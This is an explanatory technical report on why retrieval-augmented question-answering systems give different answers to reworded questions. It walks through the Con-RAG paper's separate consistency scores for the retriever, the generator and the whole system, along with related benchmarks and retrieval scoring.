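# Why retrieval-augmented systems answer reworded questions differently, and how to tell whether the retriever or the generator is responsible

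## What a retrieval-augmented system does and what it means for it to be consistent

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, first picks out documents that look relevant to the question. A language model, the generator, then writes an answer from the question and those documents. The method is useful to banks and hospitals because the collection can include information that the model's training did not cover, such as last week's fee schedule.

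People often word the same question differently. One bank customer types "How do I close my savings account?" and another types "What steps should I take to shut down my savings account?" Both want the same instructions, but a retrieval-augmented system may give them different ones. The example comes from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland. This report calls it the Con-RAG paper, after the training method it proposes.

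### From a question to an answer

Before the system takes any questions, an engineer cuts the collection into chunks so that a search can return a passage instead of a whole document. The Con-RAG experiments used a snapshot of Wikipedia cut into chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very roughly 400 words each. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model has been trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so the search can find a relevant passage even when it shares few words with the question.

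When the first customer's question comes in, the same embedding model converts it to a vector. The retriever scores each chunk by how close its vector is to the question's, typically using the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps only the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. The Con-RAG experiments set k to 5. Software pastes those five chunks and the question into the prompt, which is the text the generator works from. The generator computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The software can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random with more probable tokens drawn more often.

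The Con-RAG paper writes this process as y = LLM(q, R(q)), where q is the question, R(q) is the set of retrieved documents and y is the answer. The question appears twice in the formula because the customer's wording affects the answer both through the documents retrieved and directly, since the prompt contains the question along with the documents.

The two customers can therefore get different answers for several reasons. "Close" and "shut down" give slightly different vectors, which need not matter if the same five chunks rank highest in the same order. But suppose the fifth and sixth chunks have nearly equal scores, and one describes closing an account by phone while the other describes closing it at a branch. A small change in the scores can swap them, and because only the top five are kept, one customer's prompt then includes the phone instructions and the other's includes the branch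 instructions. Even when both prompts contain identical chunks, the questions are still worded differently, which changes the token probabilities. If one answer opens with "Call" and the other with "Visit", that difference affects every later token. With sampling, even one customer who asks the identical question twice can get two answers. The Con-RAG evaluations used greedy decoding to exclude this last effect.

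### What counts as the same answer

A paraphrase set is a group of differently worded versions of one question that should all receive the same answer. A system has information consistency when its answers to a paraphrase set convey the same core content, even if their wording differs. For example, "visit a branch with photo ID" and "bring photo identification to one of our branches" are consistent answers.

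This definition requires more than the absence of contradiction. If one answer tells a customer that she must first move her balance and the other doesn't mention a balance, the two answers are compatible, but only one customer has the information. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses a broader definition that counts similar use of language in similar settings, or simply avoiding contradictions, as consistency. The two savings-account answers could be consistent under that definition but not under the stricter one.

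A system can be consistent and still be wrong, because consistency compares its answers only with one another. Accuracy compares each answer with the facts, or in practice with a reference answer. Some published scores combine the two. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) counts two answers as aligned when both are right or both are wrong, even if the two wrong answers are quite different.

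Faithfulness is a separate property, which is whether an answer agrees with the documents in the prompt. Both bank customers can get faithful answers that differ, because the retriever supplied the phone procedure to one and the branch procedure to the other. A generator can also, at least in principle, be consistent but unfaithful if it ignores its documents and repeats something from its training data.

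Robustness here means staying correct when someone disturbs the question. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it on language models without retrieval. They took only the questions a model had answered correctly, had a second model rewrite them, and counted how often the answer became wrong. They had trained the second model to find paraphrases that cause errors, so the results describe hard cases, not everyday rewording. With five such paraphrases per question, GPT-5 gave at least one wrong answer on 26% of the questions it had first answered correctly in SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 87%. But GPT-5 had answered only 55% of the original questions correctly, and the score leaves out the rest. A model could give the same wrong answer to every wording of those questions, or a different one each time,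 without changing its robustness score.

### Accurate but inconsistent, consistent but wrong

The first case can occur when a question has several correct answers. Asked in two ways for a country that borders Greece, a model might fill in Albania once and Bulgaria once. Both answers are right, but they carry different information. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and excludes such questions from its consistency score for this reason.

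The same study also shows that a model can be consistent and wrong. Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-large, an early Google language model, which company had created Yahoo! Messenger, phrasing the question three different ways. It answered "Microsoft" each time, even though the product's name contains the correct answer. They also scored a dummy system that ignores the question's wording and always outputs the most common answer for that type of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. People can show a much weaker form of this pattern. The human annotators in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) were highly consistent but less accurate than the models on several tasks.

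The Con-RAG paper argues that it is better for a system to be consistently wrong than wrong in varying ways, because varying errors are less predictable. But it concedes that a consistently wrong system may look more authoritative. A customer who asks twice and gets two different answers at least has a reason to check.

### Why length matters

Take two wordings of one question. The answers can both be correct, or one can be correct, or neither. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) uses these three states to separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy, for questions in different languages, and they also explain why the two properties run together in short factual answers. If a question has a single correct answer, two correct answers must agree, and a correct and an incorrect one must disagree. Only the third state is open. Hence

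P(agree) = P(both correct) + P(both wrong in the same way).

If a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly under each of two wordings, it answers at least 2*a* − 1 of them correctly under both. Accuracy of 95% therefore guarantees agreement on at least 90% of questions, while 60% guarantees it on only 20%. So for short answers, consistency is close to accuracy when accuracy is high on every wording, but the possible gap between them grows quickly as accuracy falls.

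Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the answers but produced no detectable change in accuracy, since the newly wrong answers and the newly right ones roughly cancelled out. Those systems do not retrieve documents, but the Con-RAG experiments show the same pattern in systems that do. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, exact-match accuracy was 56.0% on the original wordings and 55.0% on the paraphrases, while more than a fifth of the answer pairs disagreed.

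High accuracy on one wording of a question does not guarantee any level of consistency across other wordings. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of its base questions correctly and was consistent on only 60.3% of the question families built around them. But those families include negations and other logical rewrites, and a simple switch to passive voice was the easiest change for most models, so the gap is a poor guide to ordinary rewording.

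Two long answers can also both be correct and still differ, because they can select different facts. One bank customer's answer may be about settling the balance and the other's about which form to fill in, and a checker with the bank's manual would mark both as correct. Results on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, give some idea of the size of the effect. An LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares answers) rated 71.3% of the Con-RAG baseline's answers to paraphrased questions correct, close to the 73.3% on TriviaQA under a lenient matching rule. But agreement between answers was 62.8% on ELI5, compared with 77.8% on TriviaQA. Part of that difference may come from the judge's stricter instructions for long answers, which told it to count answers as inconsistent if they addressed the question in different ways.

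Agreement between answers is still some evidence that they are correct. A short-answer question has one correct answer but many possible wrong ones, so errors should repeat less often. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested how well stability under paraphrase identifies correct answers. They measured the probability that a correct answer is rated more stable than an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Averaged over 16 models without retrieval, it was 0.84 on arithmetic word problems and 0.77 on short factual questions, but only 0.55 on high-school statistics. They also note that a model can get stuck on the same wrong answer, as BERT-large did with Microsoft.

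### From ParaRel to the three-level split

Researchers first studied paraphrases in language models that had no documents to consult. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a hand-checked set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Each pattern leaves a blank, so "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should end with the same television network. For each fact, they compared every pair of patterns and counted how often the model filled both blanks identically. BERT-large did best, at 61.1%, even though the test restricted its choices to plausible answers. It got only 29.5% of facts right under every pattern. BERT is a very old model by now, but newer models still have this problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four datasets, with deterministic decoding and strict checks that the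 paraphrases were equivalent, and still found that wording changed the answers substantially.

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) tested how retrieval affects consistency in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*. They ran a cleaned-up ParaRel on Atlas, a model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages per query. The small version of Atlas reached a consistency of 0.74, compared with 0.60 without retrieval (a mode it was not trained for) and 0.71 for LLaMA-65B, a far larger model without retrieval. Two wordings of the same fact shared only about half of their passages, although their query vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for queries about different subjects. When the researchers gave every wording the same relevant passages, consistency rose only to 0.79. Identical but irrelevant passages lowered it to about 0.6, so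 using the same documents helps only if they are relevant to the question. In October 2025, the Con-RAG paper formalized this separation by scoring the retriever, the generator on fixed documents, and the whole system separately. It applied these scores to generators that write free text, including answers several sentences long, for which ParaRel's test of identical words no longer works.

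## Measuring the consistency of the retriever, the generator and the whole system

If a bank's assistant answers reworded questions differently, the bank can change the embedding model or retrain the generator. The Con-RAG paper offers its three separate scores as a way to judge beforehand which is more likely to help.

### The three scores

Start with an original question q₀ and n paraphrases of it, p₁ to pₙ. The retriever returns a set of documents R(pᵢ) for each paraphrase. To compare two of these sets, divide the number of documents that appear in both by the number of distinct documents that appear in either. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Retriever consistency is its average over all pairs of paraphrases:

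C_ret = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} |R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|

For end-to-end consistency, each paraphrase goes through the whole system, which gives the answers yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(pᵢ)). A similarity function, sim, then compares every answer with every other:

C_e2e = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Generator consistency applies the same average to a different set of answers. The retriever searches once, with the original question, and the generator answers every paraphrase from the documents found in that search. If zᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(q₀)) is the answer to paraphrase i under this fixed-document condition, then

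C_gen = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The two answer formulas include each pair of answers in both orders because some similarity functions give a different value when the order is swapped. Jaccard similarity is the same in either order, so the first formula needs to include each pair only once.

Suppose a retriever returns three documents for each of three paraphrases of the savings-account question: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. The first two sets share two of four distinct documents, so their overlap is 0.5. Each shares only A with the third set, out of five distinct documents, so the other two overlaps are 0.2 and the mean is 0.3. Suppose also that the system tells the first two customers to phone and the third to visit a branch. Only one of the three answer pairs agrees, so end-to-end consistency is 0.33. If the same generator answers "phone" to all three paraphrases when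 given the original question's documents, generator consistency is 1.0. In this example, the answers disagree only when the documents differ. The difference between generator and end-to-end consistency, here 0.67, is the propagation gap. A later section examines how far it can be used to assign blame.

A single differing answer sharply lowers an average over pairs. Five paraphrases make ten pairs, so if four answers agree and the fifth differs, four pairs disagree and the score is 0.6. A three-to-two split gives 0.4. The average therefore doesn't show how many questions got uniform answers. One system averaged 77.8% on TriviaQA. If any two answers either agree or don't, and two answers that agree with a third also agree with each other, the share of its questions with at least one differing answer could be anywhere from 22% to 56%. It is 22% if all five answers differ whenever any do, and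 56% if there is never more than one odd answer. A bank that wants to know how many of its questions have this problem needs to count them directly.

Jaccard similarity also falls quickly. If the retriever returns five documents and a rewording replaces one of them, the two sets share four of six distinct documents, a similarity of 0.67. Replacing two lowers it to 0.43. A similarity of about 0.33 still corresponds to two or three shared documents out of five, although it can look like near-total disagreement.

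The overlap score does not depend on the order of the documents, although order can affect the answer. The same five documents in a different order score 1. The score also counts two passages as different even if both describe the phone procedure. Low overlap therefore shows that the generator received different text, but the information may have been the same.

### How the researchers ran the test

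The Con-RAG paper uses six sets of questions. TriviaQA and HotpotQA call for short factual answers. 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue consist of "multi-hop" questions, which require the system to combine several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. ELI5 and Natural Questions test longer answers. Natural Questions was added after the version presented at a NeurIPS workshop, which covered only the other five sets.

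None of the six comes with paraphrases, so the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B write them, and they report using five per question for evaluation. Their retriever used the e5-base-v2 embedding model and returned the top 5 of the 512-token Wikipedia chunks described earlier. They tuned this pipeline for accuracy on the original questions before measuring consistency, as a company probably would. The generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, are small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to a current system's scores, but the procedure works for any generator.

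Testing one question with five paraphrases takes six searches (one for the original and one for each paraphrase), ten generated answers (five per condition), and at least twenty comparisons between answers. The overlap score takes much less computation than the other two scores because it doesn't need the generator. A team could compute it on thousands of real questions before generating any answers.

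The researchers compared answers in two ways, with greedy decoding throughout the main experiments. BLEU measures how many words and word sequences two texts share. The other measure is the share of answer pairs that an LLM judge calls consistent. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Question set | Document overlap | Judge, end to end | Judge, fixed documents | BLEU, end to end | BLEU, fixed documents |
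|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 53.0 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 38.5 | 48.4 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 8.6 | 15.1 |

On Natural Questions the judge scores were 53.2 end to end and 68.2 with fixed documents.

On TriviaQA, the judge found 22% of answer pairs inconsistent when each paraphrase retrieved its own documents, and 11.5% when every paraphrase used the same documents. Using the same documents raised agreement in every case, by between 9 and 22 points on the judge's score, but never brought it close to 100. On MuSiQue, 30% of answer pairs still disagreed even though the generator had identical documents and did no random sampling. A bank with a system like this one therefore could not expect uniform answers from repairing the retriever alone.

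The overlap column is harder to interpret. One might expect the question sets with the most stable retrieval to have the most stable answers, but they do not. 2Wiki has the highest overlap, 52.4, and an end-to-end score of 65.5, while TriviaQA has an overlap of only 32.5 and the highest end-to-end score, 77.8. The generator's score does much better as a predictor. If you sort the five sets in the table by agreement with fixed documents, you get exactly the order of their end-to-end scores, and this also holds for Qwen-2.5-3B. (Natural Questions breaks the pattern slightly for Llama, since it ranks just below MuSiQue with fixed documents and just above it end to end.)

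I would not read this as evidence that retrieval is unimportant, because the question sets differ in many ways besides overlap. A popular trivia fact may appear in dozens of Wikipedia passages, so the retriever can return quite different documents and still supply the answer each time. Or the generator may have learned the answer in training. A MuSiQue question can depend on one particular passage, and the answer could change if the retriever misses it. To learn much about the cause, we have to compare overlap with answers question by question within one set. The researchers did this in a separate analysis, which belongs with the discussion of which component is responsible.

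### Stable accuracy, changing answers

A team that monitors only accuracy could miss all of this. The Con-RAG paper also reports how Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored against reference answers under three conditions. For the first four sets, the table gives exact match, which requires the answer to equal the reference, and, in brackets, relaxed match, which only requires the answer to contain the reference. For the two long-form sets, it gives the share of answers that an LLM judge rated factually correct.

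| Question set | Original wording | Paraphrases, own documents | Paraphrases, fixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.0 (74.0) | 55.0 (73.3) | 58.7 (75.0) |
| HotpotQA | 37.0 (42.0) | 36.4 (42.4) | 33.7 (39.4) |
| 2Wiki | 28.0 (37.0) | 25.9 (32.7) | 26.9 (33.3) |
| MuSiQue | 8.0 (12.0) | 8.3 (11.0) | 11.0 (15.0) |
| ELI5 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 61.0 | 58.8 | 57.9 |

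Paraphrasing changed exact match by about two points at most and judged accuracy by less than three, but between 22% and 52% of the answer pairs disagreed. Accuracy can stay stable because gains and losses cancel out, as in the pathology study, or because one wrong answer replaces another, as on MuSiQue. Under the relaxed rule, only 11% of the MuSiQue paraphrases got a correct answer, so at most 22% of answer pairs can contain one. Since 51.8% of pairs disagreed, the two answers were different and both wrong in at least about 30% of all pairs.

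The last column of the table shows that fixing the documents did not reliably make answers more correct, although it made them agree more on every question set. Compared with paraphrases that retrieved their own documents, accuracy rose on TriviaQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue and fell on the other three. If the documents for the original wording were simply better, accuracy should have risen on all six. Fixing the documents gives every paraphrase the same evidence, even if that evidence is bad.

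Qwen-2.5-3B behaved similarly except on TriviaQA, where its relaxed-match accuracy was 58.0% on the original questions and 64.3% on the paraphrases. The paraphrases may have been easier, since the model that wrote them had seen the answers. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was slightly lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Whether the paraphrases ask the same question

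All three scores assume that the paraphrases mean the same thing. If one of five paraphrases has a different meaning, a perfectly reliable system should answer it differently. Four of the ten pairs will then disagree, and the system will score 0.6 even though its answers are correct.

Paraphrasing a question can change its correct answer. The Con-RAG researchers found that their paraphrasing model had turned a question about a person's nationality, whose answer was "American", into one about the person's ethnic background. Someone can be American by nationality and Irish by background. The researchers therefore included the reference answer, often called the gold answer, in the paraphrasing prompt and required every paraphrase to have that exact answer. They did not give the reference answer to the retrieval-augmented system.

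On HotpotQA, exact match was 37.0% for the original questions, 36.4% for paraphrases written with the gold answer and 27.4% for paraphrases written without it. Relaxed match was 42.0%, 42.4% and 35.4%, respectively. The researchers conclude that many of the paraphrases written without the answer had changed the meaning of the original questions.

That is probably right, but accuracy only indirectly tests whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A paraphrase can mean the same as the original and still be harder to answer, for instance because it replaces a word in the relevant Wikipedia passage with one the passage doesn't contain. Some of the nine-point difference could therefore come from retrieval failures, which the test is supposed to detect, rather than from changes in meaning. Someone has to read the paraphrases to tell the two apart.

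The paraphrases could also be easier than the original questions, because a writer who knows the answer can resolve an ambiguity that a real customer would leave in. The researchers report seeing no case of the gold answer leaking into a paraphrase, and the nearly unchanged accuracy on HotpotQA suggests that the paraphrases did not become easier there. Still, a customer asking how to close her account does not know the answer when she picks her words, so questions that people have reworded themselves are a more realistic test. The discussion of search agents returns to such questions.

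For ELI5 and Natural Questions, the paraphrasing prompt did not include a gold answer and only asked for paraphrases that keep the meaning and "lead to similar answers". The researchers say drift does not arise in these sets. I think the evidence for this is weaker than for HotpotQA. Judged accuracy on ELI5 fell only from 74.0% to 71.3%, but a judge that checks whether an answer is factually correct may well pass a correct answer to a slightly different question. Some of the disagreement on ELI5 could therefore come from the paraphrases.

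A bank can avoid much of this trouble because its staff know the subject. They can read a few hundred paraphrases and discard any that a customer adviser would answer differently from the original question. For example, a language model may classify "close my account" and "freeze my account" as paraphrases, but an adviser would know they are different requests.

### Comparing answers by their words

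The formulas leave the similarity function open. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how closely a program's translation matches a human one. In the consistency test, one answer takes the place of the translation and the other takes the place of the human reference. The calculation starts with the share of the first answer's words that also occur in the second, counting a repeated word only as often as the second answer contains it. It can do the same for sequences of two, three or four words. If pₙ is the share for sequences of n words and wₙ is the weight given to it,

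BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

The factor BP penalizes short answers, which could otherwise score well by containing only a few words likely to match. If the first answer has c words and the second has r, BP is 1 when c > r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

BLEU can score answers that disagree higher than answers that agree. The two answers used earlier as an example of consistency, "Visit a branch with photo ID" and "bring photo identification to one of our branches", share only the word "photo". Counting single words only, BLEU is 1/6 × exp(1 − 8/6), or about 0.12, when the shorter answer is scored against the longer, and 1/8, or about 0.13, the other way round. If two-word sequences count as well, it is zero. By contrast, "the fee is refundable within 30 days" and "the fee is refundable within 90 days" share six of seven words and score 0.86 on single words, although a customer who relies on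 the wrong one loses her money.

With Llama-3.1-8B, end-to-end consistency on ELI5 is 8.6 by BLEU and 62.8 by the judge's score. The gap is large because a long answer can be worded in many ways. ELI5 is by far the least consistent of the five datasets in the table by BLEU, but third by the judge's score. The gap is smaller on TriviaQA (53.0 by BLEU and 77.8 by the judge's score), where a correct answer may be only a name.

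The two measures can disagree about which system is better. On MuSiQue, having the generator write out reasoning steps before its answer lowered BLEU from 27.9 to 16.1 but raised the judge's score from 48.2 to 53.7. Training the generator to imitate reference answers had the opposite effect on ELI5, raising BLEU from 8.6 to 15.3 and lowering the judge's score from 62.8 to 40.8. Someone who cared about content but had only the BLEU scores would have picked the wrong system both times.

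Other similarity functions lie between word matching and a judge. BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in two texts, so "ID" and "identification" can count as a near match. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, which should help distinguish "30 days" from "90 days". The Con-RAG paper lists both as options, but its main tables use only BLEU and a judge.

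### Comparing answers with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can in principle recognize that the two instructions about photo ID agree and the two refund periods do not. How well it does so depends on the model and the prompt. Con-RAG uses one prompt for short answers, which asks whether the two answers are "consistent with each other", and another for long answers, which asks whether both present the same core information.

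Neither prompt includes the question. This makes no difference for many pairs, but sometimes the verdict depends on the question. For example, "Paris" and "France" are both right if someone asks where the Louvre is, but only "Paris" is right if someone asks for the city. The two words alone don't show which question was asked. With long answers, what counts as core information depends on what the customer wanted to know, which the judge must infer from the answers.

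The prompt for short answers is also looser than the definition of information consistency. Its phrase "consistent with each other" could mean only that the answers don't contradict each other, so two answers that give different facts could be judged consistent. The stricter prompt for long answers rules this out.

Under both prompts, the judge must answer yes or no, even when two long answers share four facts and differ on a fifth. Answer 1 can also be close enough to answer 2 to match, and answer 2 to answer 3, while 1 and 3 are too far apart. The earlier calculation of the share of affected questions therefore had to assume that this never happens.

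There is a further complication when comparing generators. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to judge all the Llama-3.1-8B answers and GPT-4o to judge all the Qwen-2.5-3B answers. Qwen's results were as follows (the document overlap is the same as before, since the retriever and the paraphrases are the same):

| Question set | Judge, end to end | Judge, fixed documents | BLEU, end to end | BLEU, fixed documents |
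|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.0 | 87.5 | 47.9 | 58.6 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 77.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| 2Wiki | 62.6 | 70.7 | 32.3 | 44.6 |
| MuSiQue | 49.5 | 67.3 | 25.7 | 45.7 |
| ELI5 | 35.3 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

On the four sets with short answers, the end-to-end judge scores of the two generators are within five points of each other. On ELI5 they are 27.5 points apart, 62.8 for Llama and 35.3 for Qwen, although BLEU differs by only two points. The smaller Qwen model may change the content of its long answers more often, GPT-4o may be stricter about what counts as the same core information, or the Llama judge may be lenient towards a generator from its own family. We can't tell which from the published scores. Running both judges on both sets of answers would help considerably, and it would take little extra work because the answers already exist.

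Comparisons within one generator are more reliable. The same judge scored Qwen's ELI5 answers with fixed documents and with their own documents, so the rise from 35.3 to 62.3 cannot come from a change of judge. A consistently strict judge would lower both figures, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the absolute level matters, as when a bank has promised its regulator that 95% of answer pairs will agree, people need to label a sample of pairs and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

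### How precise the scores are

The Con-RAG paper gives no error bars. In its checklist, it marks the item on statistical significance as not applicable, an answer reserved for papers without experiments.

Each set probably had about 100 questions, judging from the reported accuracies. On the original wordings, all 19 exact-match, relaxed-match and judged accuracies of the two untrained systems are whole percentages, which 100 questions would produce and a larger sample almost never would. The accuracies on paraphrases mostly fit 300 answers, or three wordings per question, rather than the 500 that five paraphrases would give. This inference from rounding may be wrong, but the sample was almost certainly small.

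With 100 questions, a 95% confidence interval could extend up to 8 points either side of TriviaQA's end-to-end score of 77.8, and up to 10 points either side of MuSiQue's 48.2. The ten pairs from each question narrow the interval less than independent pairs would, because they all come from the same five answers and tend to disagree together if the question is hard. The number of questions therefore matters more than the number of pairs, and anyone who computes an interval by resampling should resample whole questions.

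This rules out several of the comparisons above. HotpotQA at 62.5, ELI5 at 62.8 and 2Wiki at 65.5 are effectively tied, and the exact agreement between the two rankings of question sets is partly luck. The small changes in accuracy are well within the margin of error, so the data are compatible with both no effect of paraphrasing on accuracy and a drop of several points.

The main result is less likely to be noise because both conditions use the same questions. A question that is hard in one is usually hard in the other, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. Keeping the documents fixed raised the judge's score by at least 8 points in all six comparisons with Llama and all five with Qwen. The comparisons share questions, so they are not fully independent, but chance alone would rarely produce eleven increases this large.

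### Scoring correctness instead of agreement

Many tests of retrieval-augmented systems also change the question or the documents, but compare each answer with a reference answer rather than with the other answers. For example, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *RARE* from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programs. They used language models to extract facts from the documents and turn those facts into questions, and tested nine generators on 6,000 of the questions.

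Their query robustness score resembles generator consistency at first sight. The document stays fixed while the question changes. Some changes are typos or synonyms, and others are grammatical rewrites or irrelevant additions written by a language model. If Q′ is the set of changed questions, d the passage known to contain the answer, and a the reference answer, the score is

(1 / |Q′|) × Σ_{q′ ∈ Q′} f(LLM(q′, d), a)

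where f is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. Because the passage contains the answer, an acceptable answer here is simply a correct one. The score is therefore the generator's accuracy on disturbed questions when it has the right passage.

If a generator gives the same wrong answer to five wordings of a question, its consistency is 1 and its query robustness is 0. If it gives five different wrong answers, both scores are 0. If it gives the correct answer to four wordings and a wrong answer to the fifth, its query robustness is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.6. An evaluation needs both scores because only consistency distinguishes the first case from the second, and only query robustness shows that the answers in the first case are wrong.

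On query robustness, GPT-4.1 scored highest with 0.645, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.549. These scores mix the difficulty of the questions with sensitivity to wording, because the formula includes questions that the generator would also have got wrong in their original wording. Llama's score therefore does not mean that rewording ruined 45% of its answers. *Hallucination-R1* avoided this problem by keeping only the questions that a model had first answered correctly.

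Zeng and colleagues also treat refusals differently. They first ask the generator each question without any documents. If it answers correctly, it should give the same answer whatever documents it later receives. If it does not, it should answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and otherwise say that the information is not available. A generator that refused every question would be perfectly consistent under the Con-RAG formulas, but under these rules it would get credit only where a refusal is appropriate. Document robustness, which is measured by altering the document while keeping the question fixed, was between 0.363 and 0.506 for the nine generators, and lower than query robustness for every one of them. The rules help explain this gap, because one of the alterations removes the answer from the passage, and a generator that could not answer without documents then has to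 say that the information is not available.

The studies also hold different documents fixed. Zeng and colleagues use a passage that they know contains the answer, while Con-RAG uses whatever the retriever found for the original question. On MuSiQue, where accuracy with fixed documents was only 11%, the five chunks may often have lacked the necessary facts. Disagreement between answers could then mean that the generator was guessing because it lacked evidence, which needs a different repair from misreading good evidence.

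Scoring correctness also has problems. Zeng and colleagues accept an answer if it matches the reference, if one text contains the other, or if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.9. This is a little worrying for financial documents, because "15%" contains "5%" and two sentences that differ in one figure can have very similar vectors. The rule could therefore accept some answers with the wrong number, and it could also reject correct answers that use unexpected wording. A person can check each verdict against a known answer, which is an advantage over a consistency score. But someone has to supply that answer, and for an open question like those in ELI5 it may not exist in any single form.

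## How rewording a question changes which documents are retrieved

In the Con-RAG experiments, two paraphrases of a question typically shared only two or three of the five documents retrieved for each. The experiments used a dense retriever, which compares vectors. Rewording also affects older keyword retrievers, which compare words, but in a different way.

### How a small change in score replaces a document

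Suppose a bank's dense retriever gives six chunks of its help pages these cosine scores:

| Chunk | "How do I close my savings account?" | "What steps should I take to shut down my savings account?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| B | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| C | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| D | 0.823 | 0.820 |
| E (closing by phone) | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| F (closing at a branch) | 0.798 | 0.808 |

The top five chunks are A to E for the first customer, and A, B, C, D and F for the second. F's score rose by 0.01, which was enough to overtake E because E had led by only 0.006. With one of the five chunks replaced, the overlap is 0.67. If F's score had risen by 0.005 instead, the overlap would have been 1. It would also have been 1 if rewording had raised all six scores by 0.1, because only the differences between scores affect the ranking.

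Let q and q′ be the vectors of the original and reworded questions, and e and f the vectors of chunks E and F, all of length 1. E's lead over F is q·(e − f). Rewording changes the lead by (q′ − q)·(e − f), which is at most |q′ − q| × |e − f|. Hagström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.88 between wordings of the same fact, which is a distance of about 0.49. If the two chunks have a cosine of 0.9, they are about 0.45 apart, and the lead can change by up to 0.22 when q′ − q and e − f point in the same direction. If they point in unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size, the typical change is only about 0.008, which is still larger than E's lead.

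The effect of rewording therefore depends largely on how many chunks score close to the cut-off. If a bank has a single page on closing accounts, the relevant chunks may score well above the rest, but a bank with forty similar pages, one for each type of account, could easily have a dozen chunks within 0.01 of the fifth-highest score. Raising k from 5 to 10 doesn't remove the problem, since the tenth and eleventh chunks can be just as close in score.

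### How a synonym affects keyword search

A keyword retriever scores a chunk by which of the question's words it contains. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word t in the question:

score(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁(1 − b + b|d|/L))

Here f(t, d) is how often the word occurs in chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length, L is the average chunk length, and k₁ and b are constants. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. If n of N chunks contain the word, a common formula for its IDF is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). For a word that occurs once in a chunk of average length, the fraction equals 1, so the word adds its IDF to the chunk's score.

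Suppose that of 10,000 chunks, 6,000 contain "account", 1,000 contain "savings" and 50 contain "close". The IDFs are 0.5, 2.3 and 5.3. If we ignore very common words such as "how" and "my", a chunk that contains each of the three words once scores 8.1 for the first customer's question. If the chunk contains neither "shut" nor "down", it scores only 2.8, about two-thirds less, for the second customer, who wrote "shut down". A notice about a branch that has shut down could now rank higher.

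BM25 ignores word order, so it gives documents practically the same scores for "How do I close my savings account?" and "My savings account: how do I close it?" A dense retriever may give the two questions different vectors.

### Whether dense or keyword search is more stable

Dense retrievers usually handle synonyms better than keyword retrievers such as BM25. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested this on 46 short documents about what people like, with questions of the form "who likes X?". They had a language model replace the liked items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's by 38.9%. They changed the documents rather than the questions, but either change creates the same mismatch in words. The embedding model's loss is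 still large, which shows that it does not treat synonyms as interchangeable.

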